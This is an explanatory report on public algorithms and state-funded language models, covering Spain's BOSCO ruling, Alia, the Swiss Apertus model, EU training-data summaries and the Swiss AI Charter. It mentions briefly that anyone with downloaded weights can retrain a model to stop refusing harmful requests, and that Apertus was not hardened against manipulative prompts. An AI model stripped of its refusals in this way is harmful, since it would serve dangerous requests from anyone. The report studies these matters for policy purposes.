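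Two lower courts sided with the government, in 2021 and 2024. The first court reasoned that an official body, not a computer program, makes the decision, and that a rejected applicant can always appeal. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the Transparency Council had changed its position on algorithms in other cases, and it stopped defending its own 2019 decision.

### The argument from intellectual property

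Spanish copyright does not cover laws, judgments or official acts. Civio had argued that BOSCO's code belonged in this category because it turns the regulations into the rules applied to each applicant. The court disagreed, holding that BOSCO is a computer program and that copyright protects it, as Civio had conceded at the hearing.

Under Spain's transparency law, an authority may rely on an exemption such as copyright only if the refusal is justified and proportionate, and it must weigh the harm from disclosure against any overriding interest in access. Copyright exists mainly to reward creators and help them recover their investment. The court found that this purpose mattered much less for a program that the administration had created itself, under a legal mandate, to perform a public task outside the market. In favor of access, the court considered the program's role in helping people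 who struggle to pay for electricity. It also noted that Spain had no independent authority checking such programs, so outside scrutiny depended on access to the code.

The court suggested that, instead of refusing access, the ministry could protect the state's copyright by forbidding Civio to circulate the code or use it for other purposes, or by requiring confidentiality. The final order contains no such conditions, but the court's reasoning allows them. The judgment therefore guarantees only Civio the right to examine the code.

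### The arguments from security and personal data

The official whose unit ran BOSCO had warned that an attacker who studied the code might find a "zero-day" vulnerability, a flaw the software's makers do not know about and so have not fixed. The attacker might then read or alter applicants' records, which show their income and whether they have a disability or have suffered gender-based violence. The National Cryptologic Centre, a state security body, added that revealing any program's source code makes its vulnerabilities more severe.

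The Supreme Court could not reopen these findings of fact, but it rejected the conclusion the lower courts drew from them. It reasoned that if a risk common to every program were enough, no one could ever obtain source code, and the security exemption would become absolute. The court considered the specific risks poorly described and limited to a narrow program, which the government's own lawyers had called merely auxiliary. It also observed that outside scrutiny can reveal flaws early, and that Spain had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, despite the same general risk.

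The exemption for personal data did not apply, because the source code contained no applicants' records. The possibility of an attacker stealing those records counted only as part of the security risk.

Finally, the court held that the functional description already released was not enough, because only the source code would let an outsider verify in detail that the program followed the regulations. This is persuasive, since a functional description sets out what officials intended the program to do, and a programmer can make an error when implementing it.

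The court held that transparency may sometimes require access to source code, especially when a program automatically grants or refuses social rights. It did not establish a general right to the code of every public program. The case for access would be weaker for a program that helped officials draft letters.

### After the judgment

At the end of 2025 Civio still did not have the code, and it made enforcing the judgment one of its aims for 2026. According to its annual management report, Spanish authorities failed to comply with more than a thousand transparency rulings between 2015 and March 2025, 324 of them at central government level.

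Even full compliance would give Civio no power over BOSCO. If the foundation found another error, it could publish the finding, but only the ministry could correct the program.

### Why source code is not enough for a learned model

The Tribunal Supremo defined an algorithm as an ordered, finite set of operations, and source code as those operations written in a programming language. On this definition, anyone who can read the code can read the rule behind a decision, which is true of BOSCO. Suppose the regulations set an income limit of €12,000 for a person living alone, but a programmer mistyped it as €11,000 in the instruction that checks the applicant's income. Someone reading the code could find the error and work out exactly whom it affects.

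A learned model also has source code, but the code does not contain the rule. A very simple model might multiply a household's income, in thousands of euros, by one weight and its number of members by another, add the results, and approve the discount if the total is above zero. For a family of four with an income of €18,000, the same source code can produce either decision. If training sets the weights at −1 and 5, the total is −18 + 20 = 2, and the model approves the discount. If training sets them at −1 and 4, the total is −18 + 16 = −2, and the model refuses it.

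A reader could still work out the rule from two weights, but a language model has billions, and its code mostly specifies how to multiply and combine them. The same code can run a model that refuses to insult people and one that insults them readily. The training code shows more, including how the developers filtered the data and adjusted the weights, but it does not explain a particular answer. Outsiders therefore also need the weights, or at least the chance to question the model, as the reporters did in Rotterdam.

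### The French duty to explain

France's Constitutional Council considered this problem in 2018, after a group of senators challenged a data protection law that allowed authorities to base some individual decisions solely on an algorithm. In its *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), the council upheld the law on several conditions. An authority must tell people that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain the algorithm's main features. If disclosing how the algorithm works would reveal a protected secret, the authority may not rely on the algorithm alone. People must also be able to appeal, and officials may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone.

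The authority must also control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to them. The council concluded that an authority cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, had proposed spelling out this duty to explain. According to its supporting statement, authorities do not sufficiently control deep learning, the method behind language models, and cannot explain it.

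An authority could satisfy the ban on self-revision by freezing a model, then testing and approving each new version before use. Most learned models' weights already stay fixed until a developer trains them again. The duty to explain is much harder to meet, because neither a language model's weights nor its own explanations reliably show why it gave an answer. A French authority therefore probably could not let a language model grant or refuse a benefit on its own.

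It could still have the model summarise a file for an official to decide, since the strictest conditions apply only when the algorithm is the sole basis for the decision. But an official with hundreds of files may simply accept the model's summary.

For learned models, the French approach is stricter than the Spanish one. The BOSCO judgment gives outsiders code to examine, but a ministry could comply by handing over code that explains very little. The French decision makes the authority responsible for understanding the model and limits the model's use if the authority cannot understand it.

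### Alia, the state's language model

Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez announced in February 2024 that Spain would build a public language model in Spanish and the country's other official languages. The ministry for digital transformation financed the work, partly with European Union recovery funds, and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinates it. The centre is a public consortium held by the Spanish government (60 per cent), the Catalan government (30 per cent) and the Polytechnic University of Catalonia (10 per cent).

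The largest Alia model, released in January 2025, has 40 billion weights and was trained on text in 35 European languages and on computer code. The developers halved the amount of English text and code in the training data and doubled the amount of text in Spain's official languages. A purely commercial developer would have had less reason to do this, and public ownership is supposed to give citizens some influence over such choices.

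The centre published Alia's weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. It also published its training scripts and settings, and documentation listing the data sources and the languages they cover, but not the assembled collection of training texts. Outsiders can therefore run Alia and study how the centre trained it, but they cannot search the exact texts it was trained on. Whether Alia counts as fully open depends on how closely outsiders could rebuild the collection from the list of sources.

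The minister for digital transformation answers for the project in parliament, where members can ask questions, call the minister before a committee and vote on the budget. The Tribunal de Cuentas, Spain's public audit body, can examine the spending and report its findings to parliament, and the data protection agency can investigate how the centre handled personal data. These channels of political accountability mostly work after the event, and none of these bodies has to approve a data source or a filter before training begins.

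### Applying the BOSCO reasoning to Alia

The Supreme Court has not ruled on a language model, so how its reasoning would apply to Alia can only be inferred. The public interest in access would probably weigh less than it did for BOSCO as long as Alia only produces text and is not used to decide anyone's rights. That interest would grow if an authority used the model in its decisions. When the government presented Alia, it announced two pilot projects, an internal chatbot for the tax agency and a tool to help family doctors detect heart failure. The case for disclosing a modified version used for such work would be stronger than the case for disclosing the general model.

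The case for access to Alia's code is close to the one that Civio won. A public body wrote the code with public money, and it should contain no personal records. The copyright argument against disclosure would be stronger for any components owned by private software companies, because the court gave the state's copyright little weight on the ground that the state had created the program itself. But access to the code would achieve less than in BOSCO's case, because Alia's code contains no eligibility rule to compare with the law. If an authority used Alia to assess applications, its system prompt would be more revealing than the code. An outsider could compare the prompt's instructions with the regulations, although the model might not follow those instructions.

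The weights probably count as public information, because Spanish law covers any content that a public body produces in its work, whatever the format. The centre has already published the main model's weights, so a dispute would more likely concern checkpoints or a version adapted for one agency. Any copyright the state has in them would again be a weak reason to withhold them. Security could matter more than it did for BOSCO, because anyone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing harmful requests, and the owner cannot recall copies. This danger is limited for a model as modest as Alia, but a court might well find that it outweighed the interest in publication for a frontier model.

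Personal data could also become an obstacle to releasing the weights. BOSCO's code contained none, but language models sometimes memorise passages from their training texts, including names and contact details. A version trained on tax or medical files would carry a much greater risk than one trained on public web pages. A court would want to know how easily someone could extract the records before ordering the release.

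The training data would be the hardest part to obtain. The transparency law requires people's express consent before an authority releases information that reveals their religion or political beliefs, unless they have clearly made it public themselves. The law also strictly protects health information. A large collection of web text is likely to contain all three kinds. Much of the text also belongs to publishers and writers, who did not create it for the state and may depend on income from it. The court's main reason for discounting copyright in BOSCO would not apply to their work.

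But the same law requires partial access when an exemption covers only some of the information. It could therefore force the centre to disclose its filtering rules, the number of documents it removed and a full list of sources, which is more than the summary EU rules require. The safeguards the court suggested for BOSCO offer a compromise on the texts themselves. Researchers could search the collection under a duty of confidentiality and publish their findings without copying the texts.

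## Apertus: a Swiss public model with open training data

Apertus (Latin for "open") is a language model that two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). In September 2025 they released its weights, its training code and the scripts that rebuild its training data. Switzerland has thus gone further than Spain, which lists the sources behind Alia but has not published the assembled texts.

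Apertus 1.0 comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Both were trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40 per cent of it non-English. The larger model used up to 4,096 graphics processors at once on the centre's supercomputer, Alps, according to the project's technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025).

Version 1.5 followed in July 2026. The team continued pre-training from the version 1.0 weights, with another 4 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger one. The new version accepts images and audio as well as text and has an optional mode in which it reasons before answering.

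### Where the training text came from

For version 1.0, the team relied on collections that other groups had published. Most of them come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. FineWeb-Edu, an English collection, keeps pages that a classifier rated as educational. FineWeb-2 supplies most of the text in other languages. The team added computer code under permissive licences, mathematical web pages, Wikipedia, and translated texts such as the proceedings of the European Parliament.

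The team trained the models on this material in stages, starting with broad web text and moving to stricter selections with more mathematics and code. In the 20 best-represented languages after English, for example, it first used the top-rated third of pages and later only the top-rated tenth. These ratings reflect someone's judgement about which text is worth learning from. Both the full and the filtered collections are public, so outsiders can compare them to see which pages the filter dropped.

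### Applying opt-outs to old copies

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which pages not to copy. Many owners blocked AI crawlers only after Common Crawl had copied their pages. Developers who respect these files usually check them only at the time of crawling, so the older copies stay in the training data.

The Apertus team applied website owners' recent opt-outs to older copies of their pages. It ranked websites by how much text they contributed and selected the top million in English and the top million in other languages. It then fetched the January 2025 version of each reachable site's robots.txt file and removed any content the file closed to AI crawlers from all the web text gathered between 2013 and 2024. If a newspaper first blocked these crawlers in 2024, the team also removed its articles from 2015. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that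 this step removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of the tokens in other languages.

The filter has gaps. The team treated a missing robots.txt file as permission, and it did not check sites outside the two lists. Site owners set these files, and they may not be the authors of what they host. If someone copies an article to a site that allows crawling, the copy stays in the training data. Copyright covers most web pages, and the filter removed only those whose site owners had objected, so Swissinfo's *Fact and fiction about the Swiss AI model Apertus* goes too far in stating that the data include no copyrighted works.

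### Filtering personal data and abusive text

To protect privacy, the team used software to find email addresses, IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) and international bank account numbers in the text and replace them with placeholders. The software could find these kinds of personal data because they follow fixed patterns. Names, home addresses and medical details have no such pattern, so this step left them in. The team skipped code and mathematics, where the search produced too many false alarms.

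The team also trained toxicity classifiers in nine languages and removed the 5 per cent of documents in each language that scored as most toxic. It published the classifiers, so researchers can test whether they wrongly flag text such as discussions of racism. The nine languages do not include Romansh, one of Switzerland's four national languages.

The team filtered the data before training because safeguards added later are easy to undo in a model that anyone can download. For the same reason, they did not try to make Apertus resist prompts designed to trick it, and left that protection to whoever runs the model as a service.

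### A training objective that hinders memorisation

A model that repeats memorised passages word for word can breach copyright as well as privacy, so Apertus's developers changed the error that training reduces. Ordinary pre-training averages the error −log p over every token. The developers instead used a variant called the Goldfish loss, which skips about one token in 50:

L = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log pᵢ

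Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave token i, Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts and 0 if the software skips it, and |G| is the number of tokens that count.

Suppose a web page contains the sentence "Anna keeps the spare key under the blue flowerpot", and the software skips "blue". Training improves the model's prediction of every other word, but doesn't teach it that "blue" comes after "under the" in this sentence. If someone later prompts the model with the beginning of the sentence, it has to guess the colour. A passage of 500 tokens has about ten such gaps. If the model had an even chance of guessing each one correctly, it would reproduce the whole passage about once in a thousand attempts.

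The software must skip the same tokens each time the model trains on the passage, or the model would learn the missing ones on the next pass. The software therefore uses a fixed calculation on the 50 tokens before each token to determine whether to skip it.

To test the method, the team planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data, some once and others up to 128 times. They gave the trained models the beginning of each passage and compared the continuations with the original text. The average overlap was about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as for passages the models had never seen.

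The method failed for famous texts. Of 10,672 passages, the models reproduced 22 with an overlap of at least 0.7, all from works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web holds many copies of these works with slightly different line breaks. A single changed token can change which tokens the software skips, so the model can learn from one copy what the software skipped in another. The same weakness probably affects song lyrics and widely copied news stories, which are often still under copyright. Schlag, one of the project's leaders, promises "no memorisation" on a slide in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, a stronger claim than these results support.

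### What outsiders can do with the release

| What the team published for version 1.0 | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights, before and after post-training | Run the model privately, study its internal activity, adapt it |
| Checkpoints from during training | Find out when an ability or a bias appeared |
| Scripts that rebuild the training data | Check whether a website or text is in the data |
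| Training code, settings and logs | Look for mistakes, or train another model the same way |
| Post-training data and the charter | See which sample answers and principles shaped the model |
| Test suite | Repeat the team's own measurements |

The licence allows anyone to modify the model and sell services based on it. The canton of Ticino runs Apertus in-house to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider. The Basel news site Bajour uses it to search years of transcripts from the cantonal parliament for politicians who have changed their positions. AI Singapore, a national research programme, adapted it for South-East Asian languages.

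Far fewer people can use the data scripts, because the collections run to hundreds of terabytes. A university could rebuild them, but a citizen who wants to know whether the training data includes her blog would need a search service. Even a complete training recipe does not prove that the developers followed it, a problem the OPEN-1B project tries to solve.

Version 1.5 was less open at release. To download it, users must share their contact details and accept a usage policy. Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the model's official description, said the technical report, benchmark results and intermediate checkpoints would follow "in the coming weeks".

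People can ask the Apertus team to remove their personal data or copyrighted work. The team then updates its filters. It promises new weights at least every six months and advises users to switch to them, but it cannot recall the copies they already have. New filters may also do little to remove what the model has already learned if the next version continues from the old weights, as version 1.5 did.

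### Tracing an answer to the training text

Open training data makes it possible to build a search service that compares a model's answers with the data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes such a tool for the Allen Institute's model OLMo. It finds phrases in an answer that appear word for word in the model's training data, which comprise 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. A search takes about four and a half seconds.

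The tool is fast because its developers built an index in advance that lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. To look up a phrase, the software goes to the middle of the list, rules out the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats with the remaining half. About 42 steps are enough to search 4.6 trillion positions. The tool then keeps the most distinctive matches, which are usually long or contain rare words, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance to the whole conversation.

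In one example, OLMo answered that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool found the same words in the training data and identified the web page they came from, so a user could judge whether the source was reliable. In another, OLMo solved a competition problem that required the number of ways to choose 4 items from 10. The calculation giving 210 appeared word for word in its post-training data, so that step is weak evidence that the model can reason.

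A match does not prove that the document caused the answer, because the model may have learned the same fact from many other pages or put the phrase together from common patterns. A match also does not show that the answer is true, since the training page may be wrong. Liu and colleagues give both warnings. Some methods try to measure a document's actual influence on an answer, but they need too much computing power for trillions of tokens.

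The absence of a match also proves little. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on copied code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the exact match, and for passages longer than 15 tokens the tool ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did. The same limit applies to political bias, because a model's slant on a referendum might come from thousands of articles that share no distinctive phrase with its answer.

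Even so, nobody outside the company could build a comparable tool for a model with secret training data. Open data also make privacy harder to protect, because a tool like this helps people find the personal details and offensive passages that the filters missed.

### The training-data summary that EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training data, even if it keeps the data secret. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the summary's form, which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline".

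Providers must state the types and amounts of data, name the public datasets and list the private ones, and say whether they used their own customers' data. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that providers that scraped the web must also name the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of data taken, or the top 5 per cent for small firms. Under the 10 per cent rule, a developer that scraped a million domains would name 100,000 of them, and the owners of the other 900,000 could not tell from the list whether their sites had been scraped. Apertus's scripts would let any site owner check whether their site was in its training data.

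The duty took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found no meaningful summaries for the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to examine models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). For some models, enforcement begins only in 2027.

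*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading the summaries on their transparency and their usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, publishes the running results in *GPAI Training Transparency*. By early December 2026 the lab had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that lacked one.

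| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | A | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| PLLuM 12B (Polish digital ministry) | B+ | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |

The companies' summaries were vague where rights holders most needed detail. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Many said they used Common Crawl without specifying which edition.

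Apertus's summary for version 1.5 had similar omissions. It declared the use of crawlers but gave no details about them. The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) at first graded the summary C for transparency and C+ for usefulness, but the grades had improved by December. These grades measure how well a provider filled in the form, not whether the answers are true. Outsiders can check the answers only if they can also see the data.

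### What Apertus cost and how well it performs

Hernández-Cano and colleagues report how much computing the training took, but not how much money. The main training run of the larger model took about 6 million processor hours, not counting failures and restarts. They estimate that repeating it, with failures and restarts included, would occupy 4,096 processors, more than a third of Alps, for about 90 days and use about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

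In the team's own tests, Apertus scored well below Llama 3.3, an open-weight model of the same size from Meta. The tests also included OLMo 2, which is fully open and less than half the size. The table gives scores out of 100 for the post-trained models.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 |
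| Short programs (MBPP) | 47.0 | 41.8 | 75.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 75.2 | 86.0 | 90.8 |
| Regional knowledge in 44 languages (INCLUDE) | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 |

Apertus did better with rare languages. It translated between German and Romansh more accurately than Llama 3.3. A commercial developer would have little reason to work on Romansh.

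Users' experience with Apertus was mixed a year after its launch, according to the Swissinfo article *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype* (Ibrahim, 2026). People had downloaded the model more than four million times, and its community manager knew of at least 70 deployments. Artificialy, a company in Ticino, often prefers it for translating sensitive documents, but finds it weaker than other open-weight models at tasks that require several independent steps. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested it in a service that answers residents' questions about the city. Version 1.5 gave more useful answers than its predecessor and more readily declined to answer when it lacked information. However, it kept to the sources it was given less well than commercial models did, and Liip has not used it for clients.

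An Artificialy researcher estimated that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. The project's leaders do not dispute the gap. Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, quoted by CSCS (2026), says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" and aims to be a model that organisations can trust and build on. That goal is reasonable for translating official documents, but it leaves the Swiss public with no control over the most capable models, which many Swiss citizens will use anyway.

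### Openness, data restrictions or money?

A developer that intends to publish its training data can only use data it is willing to show, although publishing a model's data and code does not itself make the model worse. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that full openness therefore limits what a model can learn from. Artificialy's head of deep learning agreed that private developers gain something from licensed or undisclosed data.

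The comparison with OLMo 2 suggests that openness explains only part of the gap. OLMo 2 is also fully open, has fewer than half as many weights and was trained on much less text, but it beat Apertus on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

The opt-outs may have hurt the model more than the 8 per cent figure suggests, if better-written sites, such as newspapers, tend to be the ones that object. To measure the effect, someone would have to train a second 70-billion-weight model without the filter, using another few million processor hours, and compare the two.

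Hernández-Cano and colleagues point to their training methods. Most of the rival models had gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, but Apertus 1.0 had not, which would help explain its weakness in mathematics and programming. The team also suspects that it set the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, too low for the larger model. That model outperformed the smaller one by less than is usual, and before post-training it even scored slightly lower on knowledge of Switzerland. A shortage of good data could have the same effect, but Liip saw an improvement in version 1.5 after better post-training, which suggests that training methods were at least part of the problem.

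Those methods depend partly on money. The team wrote that its tight schedule left no time to find the right learning rate through full-scale trials. A large company can afford more trial runs and can start again if one goes wrong. More computing power would also allow a larger model, and the team plans to make Apertus 2.0, due in 2027, up to ten times the size. Limited money and time therefore probably explain more of the gap between Apertus and the leading models than openness does, though the share due to data restrictions is unknown.

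### Who pays for Apertus and who directs it

The Swiss Confederation funds and supports the project, according to *Apertus* (2025), a notice from USI, the university in Lugano. Swissinfo reports 20 million Swiss francs of federal funding for the training round after version 1.0. Three researchers lead the work: Schlag at ETH Zurich, and Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut at EPFL. The Swiss National AI Institute (2026), a joint body of ETH Zurich and EPFL, names itself as the provider in its EU summary for version 1.5.

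Both universities belong to the Confederation. The federal government appoints the board that supervises them and sets their goals, and parliament votes on their funding. Political accountability for Apertus depends on these powers, but they apply to two whole universities and in practice leave decisions about one model to its researchers, who chose the datasets and filters and wrote the charter that guides the model's answers. As with Alia, members of parliament can ask questions or cut the budget, but no elected body had to approve these choices in advance.

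Website owners have a more direct influence on the model than voters do. An owner can have a site's text removed from the next round of training data by blocking AI crawlers, without asking anyone. A citizen who thinks the model should learn from more Romansh, or that it should not exist, has no comparable way to bring that about. Anyone with the skill and hardware can change their own copy, but only the team decides what goes into the official version.

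Apertus's use of the Alps supercomputer raises a similar question, because it takes up a significant share of the public computing power available for research. The project's community manager acknowledged to Ibrahim that people disagree about the allocation. A larger Apertus 2.0 will make that disagreement harder to avoid, because other publicly funded scientists cannot use the computing time it takes.

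## The Swiss AI Charter: who chooses a public model's values

People will ask a public language model about immigration, abortion and taxes, on which citizens disagree. The developers of Apertus, who work at two Swiss federal universities, trained the model to answer contested questions according to a written set of principles, the Swiss AI Charter. They wrote the charter themselves, surveyed 163 Swiss residents about it, and used a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to score answers against it. They published the charter and the scoring instructions, so outsiders can examine each step.

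### The eleven articles

The first version of the charter, dated August 2025, is a little over two pages long and has 68 numbered clauses in 11 articles. Many of the clauses would suit almost any chatbot, such as those telling it to be accurate, admit uncertainty, refuse harmful requests, and never pose as a human.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that the charter draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and federalism. This is clearest in Article 7, on collective decisions, under which the model should prefer local and decentralised solutions and encourage "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". These preferences are common in Swiss politics, but they are also political positions. A Swiss voter who wants one national health insurer instead of dozens of competing ones might reasonably object to a public model that favours decentralisation.

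### From an article to a change in the weights

The team first used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model to identify contested questions, rating prompts from 0 (a matter of fact) to 3 (the answer depends on ideology). The ratings matched 73 per cent of 800 labels from volunteers at the two universities. The volunteers were unanimous on only 52 per cent of the items. The final collection held 72,698 controversial prompts and 380,537 ordinary ones.

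For each controversial prompt, five outside models generated answers in the voices of invented characters, and Apertus generated ten of its own. Qwen3-32B then judged the answers.

Suppose the prompt is "Should Switzerland admit fewer immigrants?" and one answer gives the main arguments on each side, separates figures from opinions and leaves the choice to voters. The judge model receives the full charter, the question and this answer, and is told to rate the answer from 1 to 9. Article 7 calls for neutral information and Article 3 warns against taking sides too soon, so the rating should be high.

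The score is an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge gives a probability of 0.1 to the digit 6, 0.6 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the score is 0.1 × 6 + 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.2. The judge also compares the five best answers in pairs to rank them.

The training method, called Quantile Reward Policy Optimization, uses the answer's rank. The software calculates R, the share of Apertus's own ten answers that score no higher than this one. It then adjusts the weights to shrink the following error:

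(R − β log Z − β log(π/π₀))²

Here π is the probability the model now gives the whole answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and β limits how far the model can move. The balancing constant Z equals β(e^(1/β) − 1). The error is zero when π/π₀ = e^(R/β)/Z.

For an answer of average length, β is about 0.03. If the immigration answer ranks above all ten of Apertus's answers, R is 1 and the formula's target is to make it about 33 times as likely as before. If it ranks above only nine, the target is 1.2 times as likely, and if it ranks above eight, about 24 times less likely. Training does not reach these targets exactly, but small adjustments over many thousands of prompts make answers of the favoured kind more common.

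A reader can't tell from a score of 7.2 which article affected it. The team numbered the clauses so that the judge could base its ratings on particular ones, but the judge is instructed to reply with only a number. An outsider could estimate an article's influence by deleting it and having the judge score the same answers again, much as the reporters in Rotterdam changed one attribute at a time.

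The team also included 226 questions and answers about the charter among roughly 4.2 million sample conversations used earlier in post-training. It put a summary of the charter in the system prompt it recommends to anyone running Apertus as a chatbot, although operators can leave this out.

### Outside models as judges

Anyone can download Qwen3-32B, but Alibaba has not published its training data. Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, marks the data as unavailable in his comparison of models. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the amount of data, about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, but does not list its sources. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Outsiders can test how Qwen rates answers about protest or immigration, but they cannot trace any slant to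 its training data. It is also unknown whether any slant in Qwen affected Apertus.

The team tested the judge by having Qwen3-32B make a good answer worse step by step, for instance by adding false facts, faulty logic or typing errors, and checking whether the scores fell accordingly. This shows that the judge can recognise a bad answer, but not that it would weigh personal freedom against safety as Swiss residents would.

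For the ordinary prompts, 84 per cent of the total, the team did not score answers against the charter. It used a different outside model, a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The Chinese company Skywork had built it by training Meta's Llama 3.1 further on 26 million pairs of answers, in which people and AI systems had marked the better one. Meta has not published Llama's training data either. Most of this stage of Apertus's training therefore followed preferences from outside Switzerland, which the Swiss public had no part in choosing.

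Schlag warns in his slides that whoever trains a model "decides its values and refusals", and gives this as a reason not to leave the work to foreign companies. His team kept control of the principles by writing the charter, but left their interpretation to Alibaba's model. Other public projects have made similar compromises. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026) reports that recent versions of Singapore's SEA-LION are largely adaptations of commercial models from Google and Alibaba.

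*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a new training stage for the smaller model, in which a Qwen model reads an answer alongside the charter and writes advice on improving it. Apertus is then trained towards the answer it would be more likely to give if it had that advice. The team also tried having Apertus, the Swiss model, criticise its own answers. Its answers then followed the charter more closely, with a win rate of 73.2 per cent compared with 67.4 per cent for the Qwen judge, but mathematics performance fell by about 3 per cent, so the team kept Qwen.

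The team skipped the charter stage for the larger version 1.5 model because early trials made it worse at mathematics, which the team later traced to a configuration error. The model still scored 72.2 out of 100 on the team's test of adherence to the charter, above the smaller model's 66.7. At both sizes, the score had already risen by more than 20 points during general preference training, in which Qwen models rated qualities such as helpfulness. This suggests that the test mostly measures good behaviour common to commercial assistants and very little that is distinctively Swiss.

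Outside models can also influence Apertus unintentionally. Version 1.5's output sometimes names another company as its maker, although the team found no such claim in the model's post-training data. Xu and colleagues suspect that text written by other models carried the trait over. *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) reported that the first version reproduced biases present in large commercial systems.

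### What the Swiss residents agreed to

The team recruited its 163 survey respondents through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and a laboratory at ETH Zurich. Respondents read the articles in random order and rated how far AI chatbots should follow each one, choosing from "always/definitely yes", "usually/probably yes", "neutral/unsure" and two matching negative answers.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues report average agreement of 97.3 per cent. They excluded neutral answers and calculated the share of the remaining answers that were positive. Of all answers, 90.8 per cent were positive, 5.7 per cent neutral and 3 per cent negative. The 97.3 per cent figure seems slightly wrong, since the published rates for the 11 articles average 96.4 per cent.

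The number of respondents is also unclear. The report says its statistics cover the roughly 88 per cent of respondents who passed an attention check. But the percentages in its table fit a group of about 185 people, and 88 per cent of 185 is 163. The table may therefore include people who failed the check.

None of this changes the overall finding that respondents liked the articles. The survey's design limits its value more. Respondents came from Prolific and a university laboratory's list, so they were not a random sample of the Swiss population. They saw a finished text and could not amend it or compare it with an alternative. They also had to accept or reject each article as a whole, so someone who wanted neutral facts but disliked the preference for gradual change in Article 7 could not accept one and reject the other.

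The most popular articles were also the least specific to Switzerland. Article 4, on preventing harm, received 97.8 per cent positive answers. Article 7 received 87.5 per cent, and respondents ranked it among the least important. Hernández-Cano and colleagues conclude that the charter "captures shared Swiss values", but a similar survey in Canada or Japan might well have produced similar numbers.

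### When principles conflict

People can agree on principles and still disagree about how a model should apply them. Swiss law permits assisted suicide if the helper has no selfish motive. Suppose a seriously ill woman asks Apertus how to contact an organisation that offers it. Under Article 4, the model should direct people who may harm themselves to professional help and put safety above "abstract or theoretical considerations", but under Article 8 it should respect her autonomy and avoid "paternalistic interventions".

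In the survey, 97.8 per cent of answers supported Article 4 and 90.7 per cent supported Article 8, so at least 88 per cent of respondents must have supported both. Some of them would want the model to give her the address, and others to direct her to a doctor or a crisis line. The survey cannot show how many hold each view.

Article 5 has rules for such conflicts, but they do not settle this one. Its presumption against irreversible consequences counts against helping her, while its preference for the least invasive option arguably counts against withholding legal information. Respondents ranked Article 5 among the least important articles, although it matters most when other articles conflict. In training, the judge model's scores therefore settled these conflicts.

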